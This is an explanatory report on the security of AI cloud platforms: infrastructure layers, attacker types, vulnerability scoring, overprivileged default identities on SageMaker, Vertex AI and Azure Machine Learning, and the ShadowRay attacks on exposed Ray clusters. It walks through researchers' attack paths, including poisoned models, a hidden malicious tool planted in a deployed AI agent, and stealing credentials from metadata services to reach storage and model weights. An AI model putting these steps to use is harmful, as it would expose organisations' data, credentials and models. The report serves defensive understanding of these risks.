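# Security of customised AI cloud configurations and of the hardware beneath them

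## The layers of an AI cloud and who can attack each one

An AI cloud is a set of data centres whose operator rents out computers for training and running AI models. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are processors built for that purpose, and most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. A customer whose work runs on the operator's machines is a tenant. One tenant may rent thousands of whole servers, another may rent a fraction of a single chip, and a third may only send requests to a model that the operator hosts. When a company or university owns its cluster, the tenants are its departments or research groups.

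An attacker in such a place can steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which encode what the model can do), read the data that goes in, falsify the results or stop the work. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the weights first because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and some computers to run it, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND did not cover falsified results or stopped work, but both matter a good deal in the lower layers, where some attacks can damage a model but not copy it.

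### From the notebook to the board

To adapt an existing language model to a company's documents, an engineer might submit a training job from a notebook, a web page that runs code in separate pieces. The notebook belongs to a cloud account, whose permissions determine what the job can access. The job runs under a service account, an identity that software uses to obtain permissions (Amazon's equivalent is a role). It gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that answers requests from the cloud machine itself. The customer sets these permissions, often by accepting the provider's suggestions. Anyone who gains control of the identity can copy any weights and training data it is allowed to read without attacking the chips, and the requests will look legitimate because the credentials are valid.

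A scheduler then decides which machines run the job. The usual choices are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which comes from web services, and a cluster may have both. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kubernetes service added alongside Slurm on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that is part of the UK's national AI research facility. On top of Kubernetes, the service uses Ray to spread work over several machines and vLLM to serve a language model's answers. A platform team from either the provider or the customer looks after this layer. An attacker who controls the scheduler can start programs on any machine it manages, read other jobs' keys, or cancel every job.

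The job runs inside a container, a packaged program that is separate from its neighbours but shares the operating system's core, called the kernel, with them. The host is the physical server underneath, together with that operating system. The customer decides what goes into the container, and whoever runs the host decides how tightly to confine it. An attacker inside one container has access to that job's data and the weights it is training. To get further, the attacker has to escape to the host, which a flaw in NVIDIA's container software made possible in 2025.

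Some providers run each tenant in a virtual machine with its own operating system, on top of a hypervisor that keeps tenants apart. Others rent out bare metal, meaning a server with no hypervisor. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* for an appliance with bare-metal hosts states that Google assumes the customer's workloads can reach the host's operating system and change its settings, because no strong boundary stops them. A bare-metal tenant shares the server with no one during the lease, but could tamper with it in ways that affect the next tenant.

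The GPU driver, the software that directs the GPU, is the layer below the operating system's general machinery. It runs with the kernel's privileges, so an attacker who subverts it usually controls that operating system. A GPU can read and write the server's main memory without going through the central processor. The IOMMU, hardware between the GPU and main memory, limits which parts of that memory the GPU may access. A tenant may install the driver in a virtual machine, but containers on a shared host all use the provider's driver. Tenants may still share a driver when NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into isolated hardware partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) points out that on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm processor to a GPU, tenants receive their partitions in containers that all share one driver, because NVIDIA's alternative with a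 separate driver for each tenant does not work on Arm.

The weights end up in the GPU's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that code and data must be unencrypted there while the GPU works on them. An attacker who controls this layer can read the weights and the users' requests, or alter results without crashing any program. The hardware's owner can usually switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect or repair flipped bits.

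The GPU also contains small processors that run firmware, software stored on a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. Gu and colleagues examined several of these processors in NVIDIA's H100. One checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for another, which then manages the whole chip. Such a chain of checks has to begin with a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct and that checks whatever loads after it. A third processor appears to produce the GPU's signed statement of its identity. Most of this firmware is closed, so customers are unlikely to be able to inspect it, and Gu and colleagues had to infer its functions from patents and intercepted messages.

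The server's board also holds a separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which the hardware's owner uses to control the machine remotely. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*, the BMC can switch the power, open a console and replace firmware even when the operating system is down. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder from the BMC, and ordinary security software can't detect one there because it runs in a higher layer. The lowest layer is the board's chips, memory modules and wiring, which only manufacturers and people with physical access can alter.

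### Who answers for which layer

Cloud providers set out which security duties are theirs and which are the client's in a "shared responsibility model". Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, clients are responsible for their software, their data and any guest operating system, including its firewall, while CoreWeave is responsible for the buildings, the network, the servers and the platform services. The division depends on the product, so the *Shared responsibility model* of Verda, another GPU provider, has separate columns for bare metal, virtual machines, containers, the provider's own console and managed model endpoints. Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* notes that the company running the infrastructure is not necessarily the one that built the model.

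Often there is also a team between the user and the cloud provider. *Shared Responsibility*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes users of the university's cloud responsible for how they configure their resources, a campus team for policies and tooling, and the commercial provider for everything below.

These documents assign duties but don't give the customer a way to check that the provider has done its part. A tenant can audit its own permissions, but it can't see whether anyone has updated the BMC. Defaults raise a different problem. Google supplies software with secure defaults for its appliance, and the customer has to run and update it securely. Under an arrangement like that, the customer soon has to deal with any default that turns out to be too permissive.

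### Why AI clusters depart from the standard set-up

AI work often needs changes to a cloud provider's standard configuration, mainly for speed, while ordinary web services run well without them. Kubernetes cannot operate a GPU by itself, so clusters add components such as NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which Isambard-AI uses, to install and manage drivers. Such components commonly run as privileged containers, for which the host lifts most of its usual restrictions, so a mistake in one does far more damage than a mistake in a web shop's container.

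Servers that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and the operating system's normal networking is too slow for that. Clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without involving the kernel. Watson and colleagues report that this traffic on Isambard-AI bypasses the kernel's isolation and that Kubernetes' network rules do not cover it. Without changes, containers on the same server would share the host's fast network devices, with nothing on that network to keep tenants apart.

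The Bristol team adopted a published fix that assigns a job a numbered domain, which the switches enforce, and binds it to an identifier that nobody can change from inside the container. This required modifying the network driver and two software libraries. The isolation is sound in design, but the operator now has to maintain patched versions of all three and port every later security update by hand. Watson and colleagues describe such modifications as poorly supported.

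Datasets and saved models run to terabytes, so many jobs share one file system instead of making copies, and a job with permission to write there can alter a model that another job will load. Quick-start templates, which set up a notebook or a cluster in minutes, tend to grant broad permissions so that nothing fails on the first try. A few customers also customise the hardware by loading their own circuits onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture with a configuration file called a bitstream.

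A company that owns its hardware can still face risks from sharing it between departments. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company cluster where code and requests from several departments share GPU memory and host logs. The company used MIG partitions, but not on the machines that served its large model across many GPUs. It also left on a cache that can reuse work from one request in another. On its busiest machines, the company therefore relied mainly on network rules and access tokens to keep departments separate.

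### Five attackers

RAND sorts attackers by their resources. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the RAND study, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights. Sorting attackers by resources helps a company decide how much to spend on security. To judge a particular defence, it is more useful to ask where the attacker starts, since an intelligence service could begin from any row of this table.

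| Attacker | Starting access | Layers in reach at once | Layers in reach after one more fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | An internet connection | Whatever faces the internet: account logins, notebooks, scheduler interfaces, some BMCs | The container or virtual machine behind it, and all that its service account may read |
| Co-tenant | A container or virtual machine on the same hardware | The shared driver and shared parts of the GPU, network and storage | The host, and from there the neighbours' work |
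| Former tenant | A past lease, typically of a whole server | During the lease: host operating system and driver, possibly the BMC and other firmware | The next tenant's work, if a change survives the handover |
| Insider | Administrator rights, or a key to the room | Scheduler, host, driver, BMC and firmware; with the key, the board | Work inside a confidential computing environment |
| Supplier | The device before delivery | Firmware, BMC, board and chips | Whatever later runs on the device |

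Each row gives an attacker's starting point, but attackers can move between rows. An outsider who steals an administrator's key is, for practical purposes, an insider. Becoming a co-tenant on many public clouds takes little more than a credit card, so a flaw that works only from inside a container still deserves attention.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the host's owner from attacking a tenant's work. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the owner should not be able to read. The tenant relies on attestation, in which someone elsewhere checks a signed report of the machine's hardware and software. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version assumes an attacker who controls the boot firmware and the hypervisor, manipulates traffic between processor and GPU, and loads different firmware onto the GPU. It does not protect availability,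 since whoever controls the host can always stop the work. It also does not cover attacks in which a laboratory opens the chip's package and probes inside. A cheaper physical attack uses an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its socket that observes or changes the signals.

Suppliers are the hardest attackers to assign to a layer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers changes made to hardware or firmware before the buyer receives it. It recommends integrity checks at start-up and physical inspection. Start-up checks can catch altered firmware but are unlikely to find a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits.

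### Four kinds of fault, and how to read a severity score

A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in working software, such as one that makes a storage folder public, and whoever chose the setting can change it. A software vulnerability is an error in code, which the maker fixes with a patch. A hardware weakness comes from a chip's design or physics. In Rowhammer, the standard example, repeatedly activating rows of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. The chip's owners can often only work around such a weakness, sometimes with a loss of speed. Deliberate tampering involves no mistake to correct, so the remedy is to restore or replace the part.

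Hardware makers and researchers do not always agree on what counts as a security issue. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GH200's MIG partitions share a set of counters and part of the driver's work, and that one tenant could use these to tell which language model a neighbour was running. NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but does not regard it as a security issue. It called the leak coarse and said that tenants who don't trust each other do not share the GPU's fast link. The researchers reply that their attack needs no shared link, and they seem to be right on that narrow point.

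Publicly known vulnerabilities receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Authorised bodies, including software vendors, open-source projects and research groups, assign these numbers, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. One customer's badly set permissions would not normally get a CVE number.

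Many records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that the score measures severity, not risk. A 9.8 means that exploitation would be easy or damaging, and usually both, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried. In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own score when the body that assigned the record's identifier, which may be the product's maker, has already given one (NIST, 2026). It also no longer analyses every entry. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists NIST's priorities, which include hypervisors and container environments but have no category for firmware. A firmware flaw can still qualify if attackers use it or federal agencies run the product.

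CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities provides evidence of attacks. An entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used or tried to use the flaw against a real system without permission, and a clear remedy. Scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not count, so the catalogue excludes GPU attacks that have only been carried out in a laboratory, however effective they are.

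Far more flaws are catalogued than are known to be exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the year's CVE numbers had reached 100,222 by the security company VulnCheck's count and 97,664 by another, against 48,150 in all of 2025. CISA had added 324 flaws to its list of exploited ones by 27 November, and only 231 of those had 2026 numbers, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). VulnCheck added 1,363 to its broader list this year, about 1.4% of the year's CVE total, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The share of flaws with no recorded exploitation is therefore more than 98% by VulnCheck's list and more than 99% by CISA's. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because evidence of attacks often surfaces months later, as NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster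 Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) cautions. VulnCheck also found that the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

US rules now follow this logic. In June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank repairs by how exposed the machine is, whether the flaw is known to have been exploited, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports a three-day deadline for repairing flaws with the worst combination. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, makes matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. The ranking works best against outside attackers. A flaw in a GPU driver scores low on public exposure because nobody can reach the driver from the internet,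 but every tenant on a shared host can reach it by design.

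## Default permissions in managed machine learning platforms

The provider of a managed machine learning platform often chooses the permissions that a customer's jobs run with. These platforms run notebooks, training jobs and model servers for customers who don't want to look after machines. They include Amazon's SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

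A training job needs an identity with permission to read data, save a model and write logs. According to the Amazon Web Services help page *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?*, SageMaker creates this identity in its web console when a customer sets up something that requires one. Amazon calls it an execution role, and by default it includes a ready-made set of permissions named AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. Google's equivalent is a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages. It appears after the customer's first background job, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. Azure uses a managed identity, which Microsoft says the system assigns by default, though customers can supply their own.

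These identities are broad because the provider doesn't yet know which data the project will use. Google Cloud warns that its predefined roles "often contain more permissions than you need". AWS's *Permissions management* explains that a SageMaker user profile without its own role takes the role of the whole workspace. An entire team may therefore act under one identity, which makes the problem worse.

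The metadata service provides the identity's credentials as a temporary token, which any program on the machine can request. Customers therefore don't have to store passwords in their code, but a malicious library can get the same token as the customer's training script. The token expires, usually within hours, but a program that is still running can request another. Unless the provider has tied the token to the original machine, a thief can also copy it and use it elsewhere.

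### From a notebook to another service

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) traces how far an attacker could get from one of these identities. Until Amazon changed it that year, SageMaker's quick setup created an execution role that could list, read and write every bucket (a named container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service) in a company's account. Suppose an engineer chose that setup, then used a notebook to load a model from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models.

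A model from Hugging Face can include a script that SageMaker runs while loading the model. Hugging Face's library has a setting that blocks such code, but Aqua Security found that SageMaker ran the script anyway, because the setting doesn't apply to SageMaker's model server. The script runs under the execution role, so it can get the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, or from an equivalent local address in some SageMaker products, and use them to open the buckets.

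Some of those buckets belong to other Amazon services. Glue, which prepares data for analysis, keeps its job scripts in a bucket whose name follows a known pattern, and it runs whatever script it finds there. Aqua's test model altered the scripts in every Glue bucket in the account so that the next Glue job would expose its credentials. The attacker would then have moved from SageMaker to Glue without exploiting an error in either service.

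The attack could continue from Glue, whose default role also had full access to storage. A corrupted Glue job could watch for new CloudFormation templates, the files from which Amazon's tools build cloud infrastructure, and add an administrator role to one just before the build began. This last stage works only if someone with permission to create roles starts a build. Aqua Security considers an attack that starts from Glue more realistic for an insider than for an outsider. An outsider could instead use a poisoned model, if an engineer mistakenly loaded it.

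In an account where other services execute files from storage, the role's storage permission also lets anyone using the role run code as those services. An administrator reading the role's settings could easily miss this because the permission appears to cover only data handling.

Amazon said the services were "operating as expected", but it changed them. SageMaker's quick setup now limits the role to the buckets created during setup, and Amazon made similar changes to Glue and to EMR, its large-scale data-processing service. Existing roles kept their permissions, and Amazon emailed affected customers asking them to narrow those roles themselves. Aqua Security also found that Ray's source code gave full storage access to the role Ray creates when it sets up a cluster on Amazon's cloud. Ray's security team had not replied when Aqua published.

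The narrower defaults may still allow the first hop. AWS says the console automatically attaches AmazonSageMakerFullAccess to a new execution role, and its guide to SageMaker roles lists default storage access to any bucket with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in its name. The names of Glue's script buckets begin with "aws-glue", so a role with the standard policy still appears able to alter Glue's scripts, although it can no longer reach the CloudFormation templates directly.

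Besides reaching storage, an attacker in a notebook may be able to move between SageMaker domains, the workspaces that a company might use to keep teams apart. In the attack that Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) describes, the attacker lists the account's roles from one team's notebook, creates a second notebook with another team's role attached, and opens it. This works because the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy lets its holder assign to a SageMaker resource any role that SageMaker can use, a permission that AWS still documents.

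Defaults from two companies can also be insecure in combination. Databricks, a data-analysis company, had customers run a set-up template that created a role with full control over permissions, and any function on Amazon's Lambda service could use that role. SageMaker has an optional policy for training pipelines that lets a notebook create Lambda functions. With both in place, Palo Alto Networks took over an entire account from a notebook, which neither company's default would have allowed alone.

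### Service agents on Vertex AI

Two early-2026 studies with almost the same title cover Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts AI agents (programs in which a language model calls software tools). *Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber, reported two attack paths in January. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, followed on 31 March, according to The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026). The two studies differ in the access an attacker starts with.

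| Study and target | Access needed | Identity obtained | What it could reach | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shparaga and Hasson, Ray on Vertex AI | The read-only Viewer role, in a project with a Ray cluster | Custom Code Service Agent | Storage, logs and the BigQuery data warehouse, to read and write | "Working as intended"; report passed to the product team |
| Shparaga and Hasson, Agent Engine | Permission to update an agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files, to read | The same |
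| Unit 42, Agent Engine | Control of the code in an agent that the customer deploys | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Every storage bucket in the project and some of Google's private software images, to read | Clearer documentation; advice to use a customer-supplied service account |

The simplest path is through Ray. Google's web console showed a link to an interactive shell on the Ray cluster's main machine, even to users with only the Viewer role. The shell gave them root access, meaning full control of the machine, which let them get the service agent's token from the metadata service. This path does not depend on Ray's lack of authentication, which is a separate weakness.

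The token's scopes also limited the damage. Scopes restrict which Google services a token works with, whatever permissions the identity has. The Custom Code Service Agent has permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have given much wider access to the project, but Shparaga and Hasson tested this and found that the scopes blocked it.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, from 2024, described an earlier way to exploit this service agent. A user with only permission to create a custom training job could run code as the agent. The researchers could then read, write and delete every storage bucket in the project and read all its BigQuery tables. Google fixed the specific problems Unit 42 reported. Less than two years later, XM Cyber reached the same agent through another feature, so the earlier fix evidently did not narrow the agent's broad permissions.

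On Agent Engine, Shparaga and Hasson replaced one of an existing agent's tools with their own code, which they hid in a currency converter. The code ran when anyone used the tool. Updating an agent normally involves uploading files to a storage bucket, but the platform accepted a public bucket from any account. The attacker therefore needed no storage permission in the victim's project. The attack then gave them permission to read all the storage there.

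Unit 42 built a malicious agent and deployed it in its own test project. A realistic victim would be a company that deploys an agent it found online without reading the code. The running agent requested its credentials from the metadata service and sent them to the researchers. Those credentials gave access to the customer's storage buckets and to private Google repositories, from which Unit 42 downloaded the images that Agent Engine runs on.

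Unit 42 found the name of a restricted Google bucket but could not open it. Google confirmed that the service agent cannot alter production images, so an attacker could not have used this access to poison other customers' agents. The token's scopes, which customers could not edit, included Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. An attacker would still have needed separate permissions to use those services, and Google does not grant these permissions by default.

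### Storage accounts on Azure

The equivalent problem on Azure involved the storage account that Azure Machine Learning created with a customer's workspace and used to store job scripts. Orca Security set up a user whose only permissions were to read and write to that account. The user replaced one of the scripts, and the next scheduled job ran the replacement.

The attacker's access depended on the identity used by the machine that ran the job. In one test, Orca Security gave the machine an identity with access to a separate store of passwords and keys, and the altered script printed a secret from it. In another, the machine had single sign-on enabled, as it is by default, so the script could act as the machine's creator, who was an owner of the whole Azure subscription. The script used this authority to make the storage-only user an owner too.

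Microsoft told Orca Security that this was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equal to access to the machines. It clarified its documentation and then changed Azure, which now takes a snapshot of a job's code when someone registers it, so later changes to the stored file don't affect existing jobs. Microsoft also promised to turn single sign-on off by default in a future version. In Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs, write access to storage also let an attacker run code under another identity. Security Affairs reported that Microsoft called this a matter of design, not a vulnerability.

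Notebooks have the same weakness as scripts. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* found that anyone with write access to the shared folder where notebooks are stored can add code to a colleague's notebook and hide it from normal view. The code runs the next time the colleague runs the whole notebook, or automatically if the notebook is scheduled.

NetSPI also found that users with the read-only Reader role could obtain the keys to this storage, which let them write to it and run code. Microsoft promptly fixed the Reader role's access, but it evidently does not consider it a flaw that users with write access to the storage can run code.

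### How common the defaults are

Few figures exist on how many customers keep these settings, and the best known come from Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*. Of the organisations that had set up SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook with root access enabled. Of those that had set up Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one running under the default service account of Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service. Tenable considers this account overprivileged. The notebooks run on Compute Engine and inherit the account from it, a layering that Tenable compares to the game Jenga.

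Tenable sells cloud security, and its sample came from its own customers. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* reports that the company analysed workloads scanned by its products between December 2022 and November 2024. Organisations that pay for scanning may be more careful than most, or may be larger and have more forgotten notebooks, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The sampling period ended before Amazon narrowed its roles in response to Aqua.

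The figures count organisations with at least one notebook that has the default, so a company with one old test notebook counts the same as a company where every notebook has it. They don't measure the share of notebooks at risk, but they suggest that few organisations change the default everywhere.

The 91% figure for root access is also less alarming than the 77% figure for overprivileged service accounts. Root lets a user alter system files and install software on the notebook's machine, but it doesn't add cloud permissions, and code without root can usually obtain the notebook's credentials anyway. An overprivileged service account, by contrast, lets an intruder move beyond the machine. Security Risk Advisors' *Privilege Escalation in AWS and GCP Machine Learning Instances* (2024) describes ways to regain root on Amazon and Google notebooks whose administrators had disabled it. Both companies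 have since patched the flaws.

### Vulnerability or customer's responsibility

The providers do not dispute what the researchers did, only what it should be called. In their view, the customer decides who may write to storage, update an agent or view a cluster, and the documentation describes the consequences of each permission. There are also alternatives to the defaults. Palo Alto Networks' article includes a reply from Amazon saying that customers who follow its guidance can avoid the problems described, and the article itself notes that quick setup is not recommended for enterprise production.

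This is a fair answer to part of the evidence. Anyone who can deploy code to a platform can expect it to run under some identity, and a company that lets staff deploy unreviewed agents has made its own mistake. The researchers also have a commercial interest, because Aqua, XM Cyber, Orca and Palo Alto Networks all sell products that look for excessive permissions. They demonstrated these paths in test environments, and none reports a criminal using one.

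The providers' answer is weaker where customers can't reasonably know what they have granted. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* shows that the permissions page leaves out service agents unless the administrator ticks a box to include Google-provided roles. An administrator who gives a contractor the Viewer role would reasonably expect it to be read-only, but with a Ray cluster in the project, the contractor could change the company's data. *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, called XM Cyber's findings a high-severity vulnerability. That seems right for the Ray path, and Microsoft's repair of the Reader role on Azure is a close precedent.

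Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes how a default on Vertex AI allowed an attack from one customer to another. When a user uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, Google's software library built a name from the project's identifier and region. If a bucket with that name existed, the library used it without checking who owned it. An attacker who knew the identifier could create the bucket first, in an unrelated account, and receive the victim's model.

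The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it. Unit 42's automated test did so in about 1.4 seconds. The replacement ran the attacker's code when the victim deployed it, and the credentials it obtained could read the victim's other deployed models. The attack worked only if the victim had not yet used the default bucket in that region. Google gave the report its top severity rating within days, added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March 2026, and added an ownership check on 15 April.

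Separating customers is the provider's job under any version of the shared responsibility model, so Google's urgency here makes sense. But a company's most valuable weights are often at risk from attacks within its own account, through a compromised colleague or a careless download. A default that is "working as intended" can meet the provider's obligations and still be unsafe for the customer.

Whether a permissive default is labelled a vulnerability also affects who learns about it. A vulnerability may get a CVE number, which scanners look for and which can put it under a repair deadline, while a permissive default gets an updated help page or, at most, an email. Customers can narrow their own roles, but only the provider can change the default for those who never read the page. Amazon and Microsoft both rejected the word "vulnerability" but improved the default, which helps customers more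 than accepting the word alone would have.

### Narrower identities and what they cost

The most direct fix is for the customer to supply the identity. On Agent Engine, now called Agent Runtime, the customer creates a service account, grants it a basic platform role and any other permissions the agent's code needs, obtains permission to use the account, and names it at deployment. If the account belongs to another project, Google Cloud requires further grants, and the customer must make sure that project does not enforce a policy against sharing accounts between projects. These steps are not difficult, but someone has to know in advance what the code will need, because a missing permission causes the job to fail.

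Customer-supplied accounts also have limits. Google Cloud allows at most 20 of them per project, region and service, so a large team can't give every job its own. For batch inference, in which a model processes many stored inputs at once, the platform uses its service agent to reach storage and BigQuery even if the customer has configured another account. A customer who has restricted the configured account may therefore still need to consider the service agent's permissions.

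Google now recommends giving each agent its own identity. By default, the agent can write logs, call models and use its own sessions and memories, but cannot read the project's storage. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a certificate ties the agent's token to the place where the agent runs, so a stolen token fails anywhere else. The certificate would have stopped the researchers from using a copied token on their own computers. Malicious code inside the agent could still use the token, so the narrow permissions matter at least as much as the certificate.

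By default, agents still use the shared service agent, as they did when XM Cyber and Unit 42 ran their tests. Customers who switch to the newer identity have to grant it access to each data source and can't use some of Google's older storage roles. Google Cloud suggests granting common permissions to all agents in a project at once and data access to each agent separately. This saves work, but data access is no longer separate if someone adds storage permissions to the common set to save time. Customers can also choose not to tie tokens to their machines, for example to share tokens between agents, though Google strongly discourages this.

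The Ray path needs a different remedy because the excessive access begins with a person's role. Shparaga and Hasson advise that anyone who doesn't need to compute on the cluster should lose the two permissions that make it visible. Google's ready-made Viewer role includes both permissions, so the customer has to write and maintain a custom role instead, and some colleagues will no longer be able to check on the cluster.

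On SageMaker, a customer can write an execution role from scratch. AWS explains that the role must then list every operation the jobs will perform, and this list grows with the project. Amazon's Role Manager tool shortens the work by suggesting permissions for a type of user and a set of tasks, though AWS's *ML activity reference* directs readers to a notice that the tool's availability has changed. The "set up for organizations" option offers more restricted roles than quick setup but requires more decisions at the start. Giving each user profile a separate role prevents a whole team from sharing one identity, but leaves more roles to keep up to date.

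Azure customers can turn off single sign-on on the machines that run jobs and give those machines an identity with few permissions, though users may then have to sign in again inside a notebook. Orca Security also recommends making important scripts immutable in storage and keeping old versions. The snapshots that Microsoft introduced block the method Orca used. They are a small nuisance for developers, who have to register a corrected script again before scheduled jobs will use it.

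Most of these difficulties arise at the start of a project, when the team wants a first result and knows least about what it will need. A workable compromise is to start with a broad role in a separate account that holds no valuable data or weights, record which permissions the jobs use, and build the production role from that record. New projects and new defaults will keep adding permissions, so the customer also has to check the configuration continuously.

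## Cluster and inference software left open to the network

In the attack on Ray in Google's Vertex AI, the attacker already had the Viewer role. When a company runs Ray on its own machines and a network setting exposes the cluster to the internet, an attacker may not need an account. Other software that schedules AI jobs or serves models can have the same weakness, because its developers assumed only trusted machines would contact it.

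### Why the software trusts its network

Software that spreads work over many machines comes largely from laboratories and companies that kept their clusters on private networks. Users logged in through a gateway, and the machines behind it exchanged jobs and data without further checks. Authentication would have required checking every message and distributing a secret to every machine, with little benefit as long as outsiders couldn't connect. Developers of inference servers, the programs that run a trained model and answer users' requests, often also assumed that outsiders couldn't connect when models outgrew single machines and the machines running them had to communicate.

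A small customisation can make that assumption false. An engineer who wants to follow a job from home may set the program to accept connections on all the machine's network addresses, including its public one, or may open the cloud firewall for an afternoon. The cluster runs as before, so people can easily forget to undo the change.

A scheduler runs the programs that people send it, so an intruder who can reach one that requires no password only has to submit a program. An intruder who reaches an ordinary web service usually still has to find an error in its code.

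### Ray's disputed vulnerability

Ray's dashboard includes an interface for submitting jobs, and until late 2025 Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting them. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing authentication in versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*.

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, fixed four other flaws that researchers reported around the same time but rejected this one. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run code remotely, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can run code by design. Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster and expects users to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. The company had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and fail to isolate their clusters.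 It still promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

Anyscale is right about what Ray is for. Its worry that a password would give users false confidence is less convincing, because it assumes that users without a password will build a private network, and many users had neither.

The dispute also left users without a patch, so installing every update did not protect them from the flaw. Its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is still marked "Disputed". Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) point out in *ShadowRay 2.0* that scanners can detect the flaw, but there is no fixed version to recommend.

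### The ShadowRay campaigns

Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023, before Anyscale published its position. Oligo Security, where Lumelsky and Elbaz work, revealed the attacks in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters and stole secrets and data from running jobs. Oligo calls ShadowRay the first known campaign against AI workloads.

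Anyscale responded with a tool that tests whether outsiders can connect to a cluster's ports, the numbered entry points for network traffic. Anyscale warns that a clean result doesn't guarantee the ports are closed to outsiders, since a firewall may redirect traffic in ways the test misses. When the tool does report an open port, it doesn't show whether Ray is behind that port or whether Ray requires a password. The tool also depended on people suspecting a problem and running it.

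In early November 2025 Oligo found a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024, by different attackers using the name IronErn440. They submitted jobs to open dashboards and used Ray's scheduler to place their program on every machine in the cluster. They also used captured clusters to search for more victims, so the campaign partly spread by itself. When a job failed, they read the error in Ray's logs, corrected the program and tried again. Comments in the code suggest that a language model wrote much of it.

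The attackers distributed their software through GitLab, a site for sharing code, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to its competitor GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. The takedowns therefore delayed them by a few days at most, and the clusters remained open to the network.

The attackers used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, they often limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors, and they named their programs after routine system processes. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. The attackers also shut down rival groups' miners and blocked their connections. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

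The attackers also copied database passwords from the settings of Ray jobs, including one that gave full control of a company's production database. They ran a denial-of-service tool on some clusters, possibly against other mining groups. The tool ties up a server's connections until the server stops responding.

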